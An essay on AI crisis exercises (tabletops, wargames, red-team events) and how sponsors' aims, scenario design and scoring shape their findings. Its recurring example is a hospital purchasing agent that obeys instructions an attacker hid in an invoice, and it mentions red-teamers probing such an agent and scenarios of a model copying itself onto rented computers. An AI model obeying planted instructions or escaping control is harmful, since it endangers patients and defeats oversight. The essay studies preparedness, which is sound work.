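# Conflicting purposes in AI crisis simulations: building capacity and producing findings

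## AI crisis exercises and the three products expected of them

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency involving artificial intelligence, such as criminals using a powerful model to attack banks or a developer losing control of a system it has built. Governments, research institutes, companies and charities run these exercises in three main formats. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants, often in assigned roles, respond to an unfolding hypothetical crisis. A wargame, which need not be about war, is a simulation in which players' decisions change what happens next. A red-team event is a session in which people try to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that its developer or users can find the flaws.

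An exercise has a sponsor, which commissions it, pays for it or lends it authority. Sponsors hope for some mix of three products: participants who have learned something, people from different organisations who can now work together, and findings solid enough to inform policy. A design that serves one of these can undermine another.

### One incident in three formats

Suppose forty hospitals use the same AI purchasing agent, a program that reads suppliers' e-mail and places orders without human approval. One Monday the agent starts cancelling insulin orders because an attacker has hidden instructions for it in an invoice.

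In a tabletop exercise, a dozen people spend two hours talking this through. Some play hospital managers, and others play the health ministry, the national cybersecurity agency and the company that built the agent. The facilitator, who runs the discussion, describes Monday morning and asks each of them what they would do. Every twenty minutes or so, the facilitator adds an "inject", a development written in advance that happens regardless of what the group has decided. For example, a newspaper gets the story, or a patients' group demands a statement. Afterwards someone writes an after-action report, which describes the exercise and its lessons or findings. Some tabletops are much smaller. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes one called HAIWIRE, which can finish in about twenty minutes. A small group draws a random AI incident, such as a chess-playing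 robot fracturing a child's finger, and then draws random injects.

A wargame on the hospital incident would put the same people into teams, probably with one team playing the attacker. If the hospitals switch the agent off, their staff must order by telephone, and the next turn starts with a backlog. If they leave it on, the attacker gets another move. Adjudication means deciding the results of the players' actions, such as how large the backlog is or whether the attacker's move works. This can be done by rule, by dice or by judgment. A run is one group playing the scenario once, and two runs of the hospital wargame may end quite differently.

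Participants in a red-team event work with the purchasing agent itself, or a copy of it, so they need no scenario. They write invoices until one makes the agent cancel an order, and they produce a list of the invoices that worked. This tests the tabletop group's assumption that an attacker could fool the agent, but it doesn't show whom the ministry would call.

Practitioners use these words loosely. Hogan and Brennen count small seminar exercises as wargames. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) treats the tabletop exercise as a mid-sized wargame, between a "decision game" of an hour or two and a full-scale game that lasts days and can take a year to plan. In July 2026, members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks in a Taiwan crisis, and *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in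 China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) called the event both a war game and a tabletop exercise. "Red team" has a second meaning in wargames, where it is often just the side that plays the adversary. Whatever label a report uses, its reader needs to know whether the players' choices changed anything and whether a real AI system was used.

### How common the exercises have become

The best figures on how many exercises have been run come from the organisers' own counts. The designers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. RAND, the American policy research institute, passed that total in about a year. Girven reported that its team had completed 52 runs by November 2025, across nine crisis scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual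 work. Each run lasted two hours, and together they totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at thirteen or fourteen players a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated page, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

Senior officials now take part in AI crisis exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior policymakers played cabinet members. In October 2026, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors decided to hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system, according to Japan's finance minister, cited in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026). *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports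 that officials had not set a date.

Companies also rehearse for crises, mostly in private. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are working through scenarios for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. Red-team events have drawn the largest public crowds, especially at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas.

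### Learning, working relationships and findings

Learning and working relationships together make up capacity building, which means improving what participants and their organisations can do. A substantive finding, by contrast, is a claim about the world, a policy or an AI system, and it is expected to hold outside the exercise.

Learning is meant for the participants and their employers. In the hospital case, the exercise might succeed if a manager learns that she can disconnect the agent without asking its developer, and still remembers this six months later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop simulations so that staff at AI companies, computing providers and government agencies remember their emergency protocols and the lessons of past close calls. Participants often learn a playbook, a written plan for who does what in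 a given kind of incident. Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND researcher who specialises in gaming, argued in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016) that the people who play a wargame learn the most from it, and that no report can reproduce the experience. If she is right, a sponsor who wants learning should focus more on choosing participants than on publishing results.

One product of an exercise is working relationships between organisations that would have to act together in a crisis. The exercise has succeeded if, in a crisis, an official would already know the AI developer's head of security, call them within the first hour and believe the answer. Financial authorities have run exercises for this purpose for some time, including two by the G7 that were not specifically about AI. The 2024 exercise, on a cross-border cyberattack, aimed to strengthen the authorities' ability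 to coordinate and communicate, according to the Bank of Canada (2026), and its 2026 successor brought finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities into one scenario.

Findings from an exercise are for people who did not take part, such as a legislator drafting emergency powers, a regulator, or an engineer who has to repair the agent. The questions in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) illustrate what these people need to know. For a scenario such as a model copying itself onto rented computers, they include who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. The paper's pilot rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and members of the research team supplied the ratings because they had no large expert panel.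 An exercise with officials who hold the relevant posts looks like an obvious way to get better answers.

How far anyone can trust those answers depends on the kind of claim. If the hospital tabletop ends with "no agency has the power to suspend the purchasing agent", a lawyer can check that against the statutes the next day, and the exercise has only raised the question. If the red-teamers report that a certain invoice cancels orders, an engineer can send the invoice again. "Ministers hesitate to suspend a system that hospitals depend on" is much harder to check because it is about how people behave. The only evidence is what one group did on one afternoon, and there may be no way to test it short of a real crisis. Bartels advised sponsors in 2016 to learn from wargames and not to try to prove things with them. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, similarly says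 that wargames can show how and why players reached an outcome but do not predict what will happen in a crisis.

### Analytic and educational games

Game designers have long used a simpler division than these three products. Analytic games are run mainly to answer a question, and educational games mainly to change what their players know or can do. Hogan and Brennen describe this split as common in the wargaming literature, where the two types are also called "experimental" and "experiential". Working relationships do not fit clearly into either type. *How Can the Coast Guard Use Gaming?* (Tingstad, Wong and Savitz, 2020) separates analytic, training and engagement uses, which is closer to what sponsors of AI exercises ask for.

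In a 2020 dissertation on games for national security policy, Bartels divided analytic games into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. Hogan and Brennen explain that the types differ by whether the sponsor wants to understand a problem or address it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or mature stage. The examples below all use the hospital incident.

| Type | What the organiser wants | An AI example |
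|---|---|---|
| System exploration (understand, early) | Experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop | Pharmacists, security researchers and the agent's developers play through the first week, and analysts map how a cancelled order turns into a shortage |
| Alternative conditions (understand, mature) | The effect of changed conditions on decisions | Two groups of ministry officials face the same cancellations; one has an independent test of the agent, the other has only the developer's word |
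| Innovation (address, early) | New options that break with the status quo | Teams look for ways to keep insulin moving without leaving the agent on everywhere or switching it off everywhere |
| Evaluation (address, mature) | A judgment of players' actions against a standard | Officials follow a draft playbook while assessors check whether they warn all forty hospitals within two hours |

The types place different demands on a sponsor. An exploration game can be useful after a single session, because it produces a list of things to investigate. An alternative-conditions game needs at least two runs that differ in one respect and match in the others, so a sponsor who funds only one afternoon will not get one. Evaluation is the type most easily confused with training. The officials with the draft playbook could be in a drill or a study, and the two would look much the same to them. A missed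 deadline in a drill counts against the officials, who then practise again, but in a study it may count against the playbook, so the organiser has to know whether the plan was bad or the players had not read it.

### How the products conflict

Organisers often claim more than one product for the same event. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as designed primarily for teaching, but they also draw insights for policymakers from it. Girven gives preparedness as the goal of RAND's sessions and also calls them a growing empirical base. Shamir and colleagues designed their three sessions to help senior officials engage with AI risks, and published the results as findings. This is not improper, but it means that one set of design decisions had to serve products that need different participants, scenarios, degrees of control and records.

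The three products call for different choices of participants. For learning, the organiser of the hospital exercise should invite people who would have to act in a crisis and who know little about AI. For relationships, the organiser wants the actual holders of the relevant posts, all together. A researcher studying how ministries decide wants people who resemble the real decision-makers, in several groups that have not discussed the exercise with each other. These aims conflict even when the same people are invited. Twenty officials in one room can form 190 pairs of acquaintances. Splitting them into two rooms of ten gives the researcher groups to compare but leaves only 90 possible pairs.

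Scenarios cause a subtler problem. A designer who wants to teach a lesson writes the scenario to bring it out, perhaps with an inject in which switching off the AI agent leaves a hospital ward without insulin. Players will remember the lesson, but nobody can report "switching off the agent causes shortages" as a finding, because the designer put it there. A designer who wants to build relationships between agencies will give every agency something to do from the start, though in reality the cybersecurity agency might not hear of the case for a week. The choice of scenario also affects findings when the aim isn't to teach. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat.

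Control is how closely the organiser keeps the session to its plan. A good teacher interrupts, explains how hidden instructions work and lets a confused team take its turn again. A researcher who did this with one group and not another could no longer compare them. But in her War on the Rocks article, Bartels warned that sticking rigidly to a design can lead to slow play, unhappy participants and less useful data, while improvised changes can wreck the plan for collecting data. She advised designers to make changes deliberately and to explain how each one affects the findings.

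To produce findings, researchers need a record of who decided what, on what information and under which rules. Bartels asked for reports that document a game's design as well as its results, so that outsiders can check the logic. Learners can manage with their own notes. Building relationships may work best with no record at all, because an official will more readily admit that her ministry has no plan if the admission stays in the room. But if no one records that admission, researchers may lose their most valuable evidence.

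Work on one product can also improve another. A player who does not know that an AI agent may obey text hidden in an invoice will spend the afternoon on the wrong problem, and researchers will learn little from her decisions about how an informed ministry would act. Half an hour of teaching makes her decisions better evidence on that question. But if researchers want to know how unprepared officials behave in the first hour, briefing the players removes the behavior they want to observe.

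Role-play can also teach errors. In an essay on games in military education, Bartels finds role-playing games well suited to exchanging knowledge among experienced people and building trust quickly, but notes that players can come away firmly convinced of false ideas. An instructor can correct these errors after a classroom game, but in an after-action report they can pass for the shared view of experts.

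Her essay also covers the US Naval War College between the world wars, which advocates of combined games like to cite because its games both educated officers and helped to develop the tactics of the Pacific campaign. She attributes the ideas to running games many times with changes to the set-up, roles and rules, while a standing research staff worked on the results between sessions. Students could experience each game as ordinary teaching, and only the faculty, who compared games from different years, could pick out new ideas and test them.

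## How sponsors, organisers and participants come to want different products

The Naval War College could decide the purpose of each of its games itself, but an AI crisis exercise usually involves organisations that answer to different people and join for different reasons. Their aims start to diverge during commissioning, before anyone has written a scenario.

Suppose the health ministry sponsors the hospital exercise, a research institute organises it, and the company that built the purchasing agent sends its head of security. Each could reasonably hope for a different product, as follows.

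| Step | Sponsor (ministry) | Organiser (institute) | Participant (head of security) | Employer (developer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | Can tell parliament that it is preparing | A new client and access to officials | Little, unless she suggested the exercise | A chance to propose the topic before a regulator does |
| Objectives | Wording that every department can support | A question worth publishing on | A subject she knows well | A focus on hospital procedure, away from the agent's flaws |
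| Funding | Control over dates and scope | Salaries, and perhaps a second contract | A free day of training | Influence, if it lends money, rooms or staff |
| Invitations | Senior names, who attract other senior names | Players who resemble real decision-makers | The telephone numbers of officials she would need | A seat in the room where officials form a view of its product |
| Report | Support for a budget request | A publication | Anonymity for anything she admitted | A look at the draft |

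The parties in the table can want different things without any of them behaving badly. The developer wants a scenario about hospital procedure, the institute may want one about the agent, and one afternoon is unlikely to be long enough for both.

### From the first request to the promised report

A first request for a simulation often gives only a topic and a format. The G7's planned drills, which EconoTimes links to the growing digitisation of finance, could train bank supervisors or test their emergency plans, and a designer would need to know which purpose was intended.

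AI companies have a further reason to rehearse. Curi reports that the companies' planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe concentrates on educating members of Congress, and that executives hope to shape the laws politicians will turn to afterwards. OpenAI describes its own exercises as preparation for a range of circumstances. The same exercise could fit both descriptions. If a legislator learns during play that the government lacks some power, she also becomes an ally for a company that wants a law on the subject.

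CNA, a research organisation that designs wargames for the US Navy and other parts of the Defense Department, tries to settle the objectives at the first meeting. Its lead wargame designer, Sepinsky (2021), in *Is It a Wargame?*, gives the three sets of questions that CNA puts to every sponsor:

1. What outcome does the organisation want from wargaming, and what should it be able to do afterwards? The health ministry might want to be able to suspend an AI agent in every hospital within a day.
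2. What should the players aim for, what should they produce during play, and what should the sponsor have in hand at the end? The ministry might ask for a list of everyone whose consent a suspension would need.
3. What must the exercise do, what can't it do, and what conditions should it respect? The ministry may have one free afternoon and want no journalists.

Sepinsky says that most wargaming organisations ask the second and third sets of questions. CNA adds the first because it makes sponsors think about what will happen to the results after the game. If a ministry can describe the list it wants but not who would use it, it has probably not decided why it is paying for an exercise.

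Paid organisers have a reason to please their sponsors. Rubel (2014), who had more than thirty years' experience in military gaming and had chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, observed in *Wargaming for Innovation* that contractors hope a happy sponsor will order a series of games. He found it hard to think of a recent game that nobody had declared a success. Even a civilian company is not free of this pressure, because a military service can put pressure on it through its other contracts. AI exercises have a similar market. RAND Europe designs bespoke games for governments and other clients, and the organisers of Intelligence Rising run paid workshops. The wish to please does limited harm in a training session, since client and organiser both want the players to learn. It is more worrying when the client is paying for a finding, because an unwelcome one could lose the organiser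 the next contract.

If an organiser needs particular people to take part, those people and their employers can bargain. When Rubel directed a game on future military concepts in 2003, one of the armed services threatened to pull out unless he included certain "advanced" concepts. An AI developer could make the same threat over a scenario in which its model causes the disaster.

Employers also gain just from taking part. In June 2024 more than fifty experts from governments and companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, spent four hours on a simulated AI incident at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise covered how government and industry can share information about threats. Companies that attend learn what officials are worried about and whom to call. CISA, the US cybersecurity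 agency, kept the simulated incident secret, as is standard practice. This also spares companies publicity about how they coped.

Officials also bring their own agendas. The German foreign policy institute DGAP (2021) designed an exercise to help EU diplomats face a taboo subject and found that the diplomats had been looking for an excuse to raise it. It warns that policymakers who attend such exercises routinely learn to manipulate the outcomes to favour aims they already hold. Designers had tried to prevent this by making colleagues compete, but the competition also reinforced old biases.

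The promised report matters most to people who want findings, but a powerful reader can suppress it. In the summer of 1941, students at Japan's Total War Research Institute simulated a war with the Allies and concluded that Japan could lose within a few years because its economy was too weak. According to Downes-Martin, a specialist in how people misuse wargames, they presented this to the prime minister and the cabinet, and the army minister immediately forbade them to make it public. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, a working group of experienced wargamers (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) complained of a more mundane distortion, in which reports present some conclusions as players' findings although they did not come from play. The group also noted that few people read the full report. Most prefer the "hot wash", the quick debriefing straight after play, which the group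 considered analytically invalid.

### Downes-Martin's three interfering parties

Some of the people with the most at stake in an exercise also have the authority to change it. In *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2014) identified three such parties in military wargames: the game director's superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor. He called them the three witches, after those in *Macbeth*. A game can't succeed without them, but all three often try to change its design, sometimes during play.

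Downes-Martin's examples come from his own career. In one major game, a superior of the director and a member of the sponsor's staff overruled the director and changed the design halfway through. The sponsor lost information it needed, and analysts could no longer relate events before the change to those after it. In another game, a retired three-star officer who was leading a team redesigned the game during play, which badly damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored it. In a third case, a sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what their superior's top priority was, but he insisted on meeting the sponsor, who flatly contradicted the staff.

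Downes-Martin gives two reasons why it is inappropriate for senior people to interfere in a game. They are rarely experts in game design, and any who once were have usually lost the skill while managing organisations. They also have a conflict of interest, because they have a stake in the decision the game is meant to inform. If the sponsor of a new weapon adjusts the rules and the weapon then does well, nobody can tell whether the weapon or the adjustment was responsible. In a later talk, he described an "outer game" in which everyone with influence over the real decision tries to manipulate the design, play, analysis and reporting of the "inner game", which is the game itself.

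Downes-Martin uses David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud to show how serious the risk is. Goodstein found three conditions in nearly all cases: the perpetrators thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an individual experiment to be exactly reproducible. AI crisis exercises could easily meet all three. But plenty of honest researchers work under the same conditions, so finding these conditions in fraud cases doesn't show how often they lead to fraud. The 2017 working group, which Downes-Martin chaired, accepted this and wrote that the risk factors do not prove bad intent.

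Downes-Martin's main remedy is an in-person interview of about an hour with the sponsor, with the responsible staff member present. The director asks four questions in a fixed order: what the sponsor wants, why, what has kept the sponsor from getting it so far, and when the sponsor is due to move to another post. The director repeats the second question for each answer until the sponsor's real priorities emerge, along with the audience the sponsor hopes to influence. The third question tends to bring out hidden agendas and earlier failures. The fourth sets the deadline, because there may be no one to act on a report that arrives after the sponsor has changed jobs. The director then writes a paper of one to three pages for the sponsor to sign or correct. In the original 2012 version of the argument, a talk also called *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin noted that the director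 may conclude at this point that the sponsor needs something other than a game.

The director can also show the signed paper to superiors early on and use it to recruit senior players rather than just invite them. Recruiting means explaining the objectives and design, accepting good ideas while there is still time, and turning away people who won't agree to play the game as designed. If a superior still orders a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage, comply, and record in the report who asked for the change and what effect it had. Downes-Martin adds that directors should have no career stake in the result, and that the sponsor should not control the gaming organisation's budget.

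This advice is based on one practitioner's experience in an organisation with ranks and orders, and parts of it transfer poorly to AI exercises. A research institute that has persuaded a minister's deputy to attend for an afternoon can't easily send the deputy home for disliking the scenario. The four questions transfer well if an election or a reshuffle replaces the rotation date.

### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

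RAND Europe ran its three European sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir and colleagues describe two turns in which the officials played their cabinet roles. In the first, criminals were using a fictional advanced model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run and which had few safeguards. Any control the cabinet had over FlowGPT did not extend to the new model.

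The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem that had grown, using time they could have spent responding. Acting against FlowGPT's developer would have meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a company the state had treated as a strategic asset. The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and depended on what the developer chose to disclose. They also debated how to protect critical infrastructure, how to use the crisis to win funding for lasting preparations, and whether to share threat intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

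From these discussions the organisers drew six priorities for governments:

- thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis;
- systematic reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks;
- independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks;
- specific, practical warnings for the organisations most at risk, which participants found more useful than broad warnings or silence;
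- international arrangements that can start working quickly, since negotiations during the simulated crisis were too slow;
- regular flows of information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage.

The stated purpose, helping officials to engage with AI risks, is a learning aim, and a session could meet it without producing any reliable claims about how governments behave. RAND still published the findings in its series of research reports. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a research aim for an American exercise in the same "Day After" series. The researchers ran its scenario, a robot insurgency, four times to understand how the United States should prepare for and respond to such developments. The same format has therefore served both purposes, so a reader can't infer the purpose from it.

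The organisers also had their own views. Seven months earlier, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), including Shamir, had argued in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe needed a preparedness plan. The scenario drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), which endorses no particular policy. Clare also co-wrote the account of the exercises, and Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, is affiliated with Mila. One of the priorities the exercises produced, independent capacity to evaluate AI, is work that the AI Security Institute does.

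None of this is evidence that anyone steered the officials. People who know enough to write a realistic AI crisis will normally have published opinions about AI crises, and the priority may be correct. But officials who play a cabinet that can't test a dangerous model are very likely to ask for a means of testing, so their request is weak evidence that real governments need one. The time they lost arguing over the crisis threshold is better evidence, because it comes from what they did and doesn't depend on their opinions about policy.

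### Vague purposes

Suppose the health ministry's objective is "to explore AI risks with senior stakeholders". The ministry may have written this in good faith because it doesn't know what it wants. Bartels pointed out in War on the Rocks that a sponsor who has seen only one or two games will struggle to understand the full range of possibilities. Questions like CNA's are usually enough to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

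The broad wording may also be deliberate and useful, because it lets all three sign up when the ministry wants a trained staff, the institute wants data and the developer wants contacts. Sepinsky defends exercises of this sort, arguing that a game can be a way to get certain people to talk to each other if nothing else will. In his experience some of the most rigorous wargames had little lasting effect on their sponsors, while quick, improvised ones made sponsors think hard about future plans. He judges a game by whether players or sponsors are better able afterwards to do what they need to do. Gil Cardona, an army officer in the 2017 working group, went further and gave the sponsor the key vote on whether a game was valid.

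A vague objective can also hide advocacy. War on the Rocks' *Play On* calls using a game to prove a predetermined conclusion the greatest failure in wargaming. Rubel warned that a game designed to validate a concept the leadership favours will do so whether or not the concept has merit. When the working group asked how someone might use a game to deceive a decision-maker, one answer was to make the objectives so general that nobody notices the bias. The group thought that, at best, people who do this believe they are right and want to avoid anything that might contradict them.

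All of these sponsors could write the same sentence about senior stakeholders, so an organiser needs another way to tell them apart. The organiser could ask which result would embarrass the sponsor, and whether the exercise could produce it. A sponsor who is unsure will find this question helpful, and one who only wants people to meet can say that the result doesn't matter. An advocate will have trouble naming an embarrassing result that the exercise could produce.

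There are good practical reasons to leave the purpose vague. An invitation "to find out whether your ministry is ready" would put off many officials who would happily attend a discussion of AI risks, and competing departments may never agree on a narrower aim. If the exercise produces only learning and working relationships, the vagueness mostly disadvantages people who accepted it.

The difficulty starts when someone publishes findings, because their readers never accepted the invitation. Sepinsky concedes that tensions arise when people mistake a gathering for a rigorous game, or the reverse. Rubel says a game can have several objectives but only one main purpose, and cites Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American exercise in which troop training needs distorted the wargame. Vagueness also hurts the sponsor. Thomas Choinski, another member of the working group, argued that a game's first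 return on investment comes when stakeholders and designers define the problem together, before anyone plays. A sponsor who skips that conversation to keep everyone on board loses this benefit. An organiser can still send a broad invitation, as long as the sponsor has agreed in writing, before play begins, which question any published findings will answer.

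## How scenarios and rules built for teaching shape the results

Even when a sponsor has agreed in writing which question the findings will answer, the designer's choices can determine the answer before anyone plays. Suppose the health ministry wants to know whether its staff would switch off the purchasing agent. The designer decides whether the attacker has reached one hospital by Monday morning or all forty, and whether a turn lasts an hour or a week. The designer also decides whether staff can limit the agent to small orders or can only switch it off. If teams score a point for every order delivered, they will tend to leave it running. If the session stops when the first ward runs out of insulin, nobody will learn whether ordering by telephone would have worked by Wednesday.

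Each of these choices narrows what players can discover. Intelligence Rising is a good case for studying this problem because its designers have published its rules, their reasons for them, and their findings.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The game began in 2017 as a free-form role-play at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. All four are heading towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

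*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, describes a game of four to six rounds, each lasting about half an hour. In each round, a team takes two actions, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or threatening force, and may keep one of them secret. Teams choose without knowing what the others will do. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once by rolling six-sided dice, with a five or six counting as a success. Each team has separate strength scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget.

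Each team also assigns its researchers, called "talent", to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. The tree has one lane for language models and one for systems that learn by trial and error. Each lane has four levels, and the highest leads to transformative AI.

A team wins if it develops transformative AI safely, or if it leads in one of the four strengths by three points for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

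These rules already contain some of the game's lessons. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge centre where much of the early work took place, describes a training workshop in which decision-makers experience the tensions of a "highly competitive environment". The designers built that competition into the game, and Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) explain in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that they made talent scarce partly because scarcity sets players against each other and pushes them towards more creative solutions. They also designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate or plan early. The facilitators' later report that companies outpaced governments in most games therefore partly reflects the game's design.

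The rules did leave governments a way out, and most teams failed to take it. This is a finding of sorts, since many of these players knew a good deal about AI, but how informative it is depends on how much time they had.

### The sped-up clock

Avin and colleagues made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they expected. They also chose the faster pace because they doubted that anyone could realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, wanted an engaging game, and thought decision-makers should prepare for rapid change even if it was far from certain. They acknowledged that the speed was a bias and said they explained it in every debrief, which is good teaching practice.

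The game's speed could affect the findings. Suppose the designers' median estimate put transformative AI twenty years away, but the game gets there in ten. If each round covers two years, a government gets five rounds instead of ten, and ten actions instead of twenty. The technology still climbs all four levels, because assigning researchers does not use up an action, so each new level arrives with half as many laws, inspections and treaties in place.

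Governments also have less freedom in how they use their actions. New AI applications bring "concerns", which are pre-written harms that players can act to reduce. A government that faces new concerns every round may spend both its actions on the previous round's problems. The facilitators did find that policies were mostly reactive.

International agreements suffer most from the lack of time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best outcomes need years of trust-building, followed by treaties with strict verification. In a short game, serious talks are likely to slip into the last round. A team that is behind then has no later round to catch up, and nobody will have time to punish it for an attack. The facilitators reported that negotiations at this stage usually failed, and that hastily drafted agreements often ended in cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. The finding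 that countries losing an AI race may attack the leader could therefore result partly from the game's compressed timeline, which the designers chose for a different reason.

This chain is an inference from the rules. Speed could also have the opposite effect, because a sudden leap in AI might frighten players into cooperating. Avin and colleagues noticed that rivals sometimes forgave spying and sabotage once they recognised a common threat. Similar groups playing the same game at two speeds would show which effect is stronger. In 2020 the designers were already exploring versions with less dramatic change.

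Gruetzemacher and colleagues have a good reply to the criticism that the game runs too fast, which is that real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than they had expected. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark performance on every question that came due in 2024 or 2025. A fast game does not distort AI progress if real progress is also fast, and the two years since have not weakened this argument.

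But the reply covers only the technology. The match that the designers describe between the game's AI progress and real progress runs to 2024, well short of transformative AI, while the broken treaties and attacks cluster at the end of the game. An accurate pace for AI also does not justify the limit of two actions a round, which the designers chose to make attention scarce. A real government has thousands of officials, who can draft a regulation, negotiate a treaty and inspect a laboratory in the same month.

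### Points and winning conditions

Frank (2012), in *Gaming the Game*, studied cadets who were using a wargame to learn ground-warfare tactics. In every session analysed, the cadets slipped in and out of what Frank calls "gamer mode", doing what wins the game even if it does not serve the lesson. They also understood the wargame differently from how their instructors expected.

A later experiment tested whether scoring could change how cadets play an educational wargame. Some groups played with points and others without. Although the points were in line with the learning objective, the groups with points played more aggressively and used their military units more extensively.

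This is better evidence about the effect of rules than the 43 games, because the experimenters varied the scoring deliberately. Commanding units in a tactical game is very different from playing the president of China for an afternoon, so the experiment can't show how strongly a winning condition would affect someone in that role. But it does show that a designer can't assume a score is harmless just because it fits the lesson.

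The designers of Intelligence Rising added formal winning and losing conditions when the game moved online, but they also simplified the technology tree and added the concerns at about the same time. Comparing games from before and after the move would therefore not isolate the effect of the winning conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves say that states often try to build up soft, hard or cyber power because these are ways to win.

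There is also evidence that the winning conditions don't explain all of the racing. Before the move online, Avin and colleagues found that players in almost all games kept putting everything they could spare into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. The rule that everyone loses if transformative AI is unsafe also gives every team a reason to slow down.

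### How 43 games became findings

The published insights come largely from the memories of three people. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design the game, ran all 43 sessions between them and co-wrote the article. The fourth author, Saeri, had not facilitated any games and led the other three through a structured discussion. Those three answered three questions separately in writing, then grouped their answers together on a virtual whiteboard.

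One of the questions was which insights about AI over the next ten years policymakers need to hear. A facilitator can answer that from general knowledge of AI, without drawing on any game. The group agreed on five main insights, including that a few companies and states hold most of the power to steer AI. A game with two companies and two governments was almost bound to show this, but the article supports it with evidence about chips, money and research talent.

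The written records were patchy. After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form with an account of events and ratings for eleven themes, including espionage, military threats and agreements, but they did so for 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. The earliest games were nearly four years old when the last one took place, and a missile strike in the final minutes is easier to remember than a regulatory compromise. The article often describes frequencies with phrases such as "a large minority" or "quite a few games", which might mean eight games or twenty.

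The authors acknowledge that because they both designed and ran the game, they pushed its stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their three sets of reflections are not independent. They also ruled differently on some player actions, which makes their games harder to compare. They note that the game gives the main roles to big firms, although start-ups were leading the development of the most innovative AI. They would like other teams to build their own games about the future of AI so that everyone can compare results.

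The findings have since reached people who never attended a debrief. Under "What they found", Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) listed a race between technology firms, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, and military action by governments that felt they were falling behind. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now owns Intelligence Rising, makes a more direct claim for a newer game called Science 2030. SXSW London's event listing, *Decision-Making at the Edge*, presents the game as an AI governance tool that identifies new risks by testing the friction between people's timelines, incentives and priorities. If designers give players conflicting incentives, the resulting friction is not a finding, though how players get around it might be.

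Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer less evidence about what players learned, although teaching is the game's main purpose. They think the game can greatly change people's beliefs, for example by making transformative AI seem possible, and that many players become humbler about strategy. They say these are impressions gathered during and just after play. In February 2025, they said a more rigorous study, with surveys and interviews, was under way.

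### Two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, runs a tabletop exercise about the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Someone who played in two runs reported that the two ended in opposite ways.

In the first run, the scenario made the US government much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. That government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second scenario, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. The other human players tried to act as they expected their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

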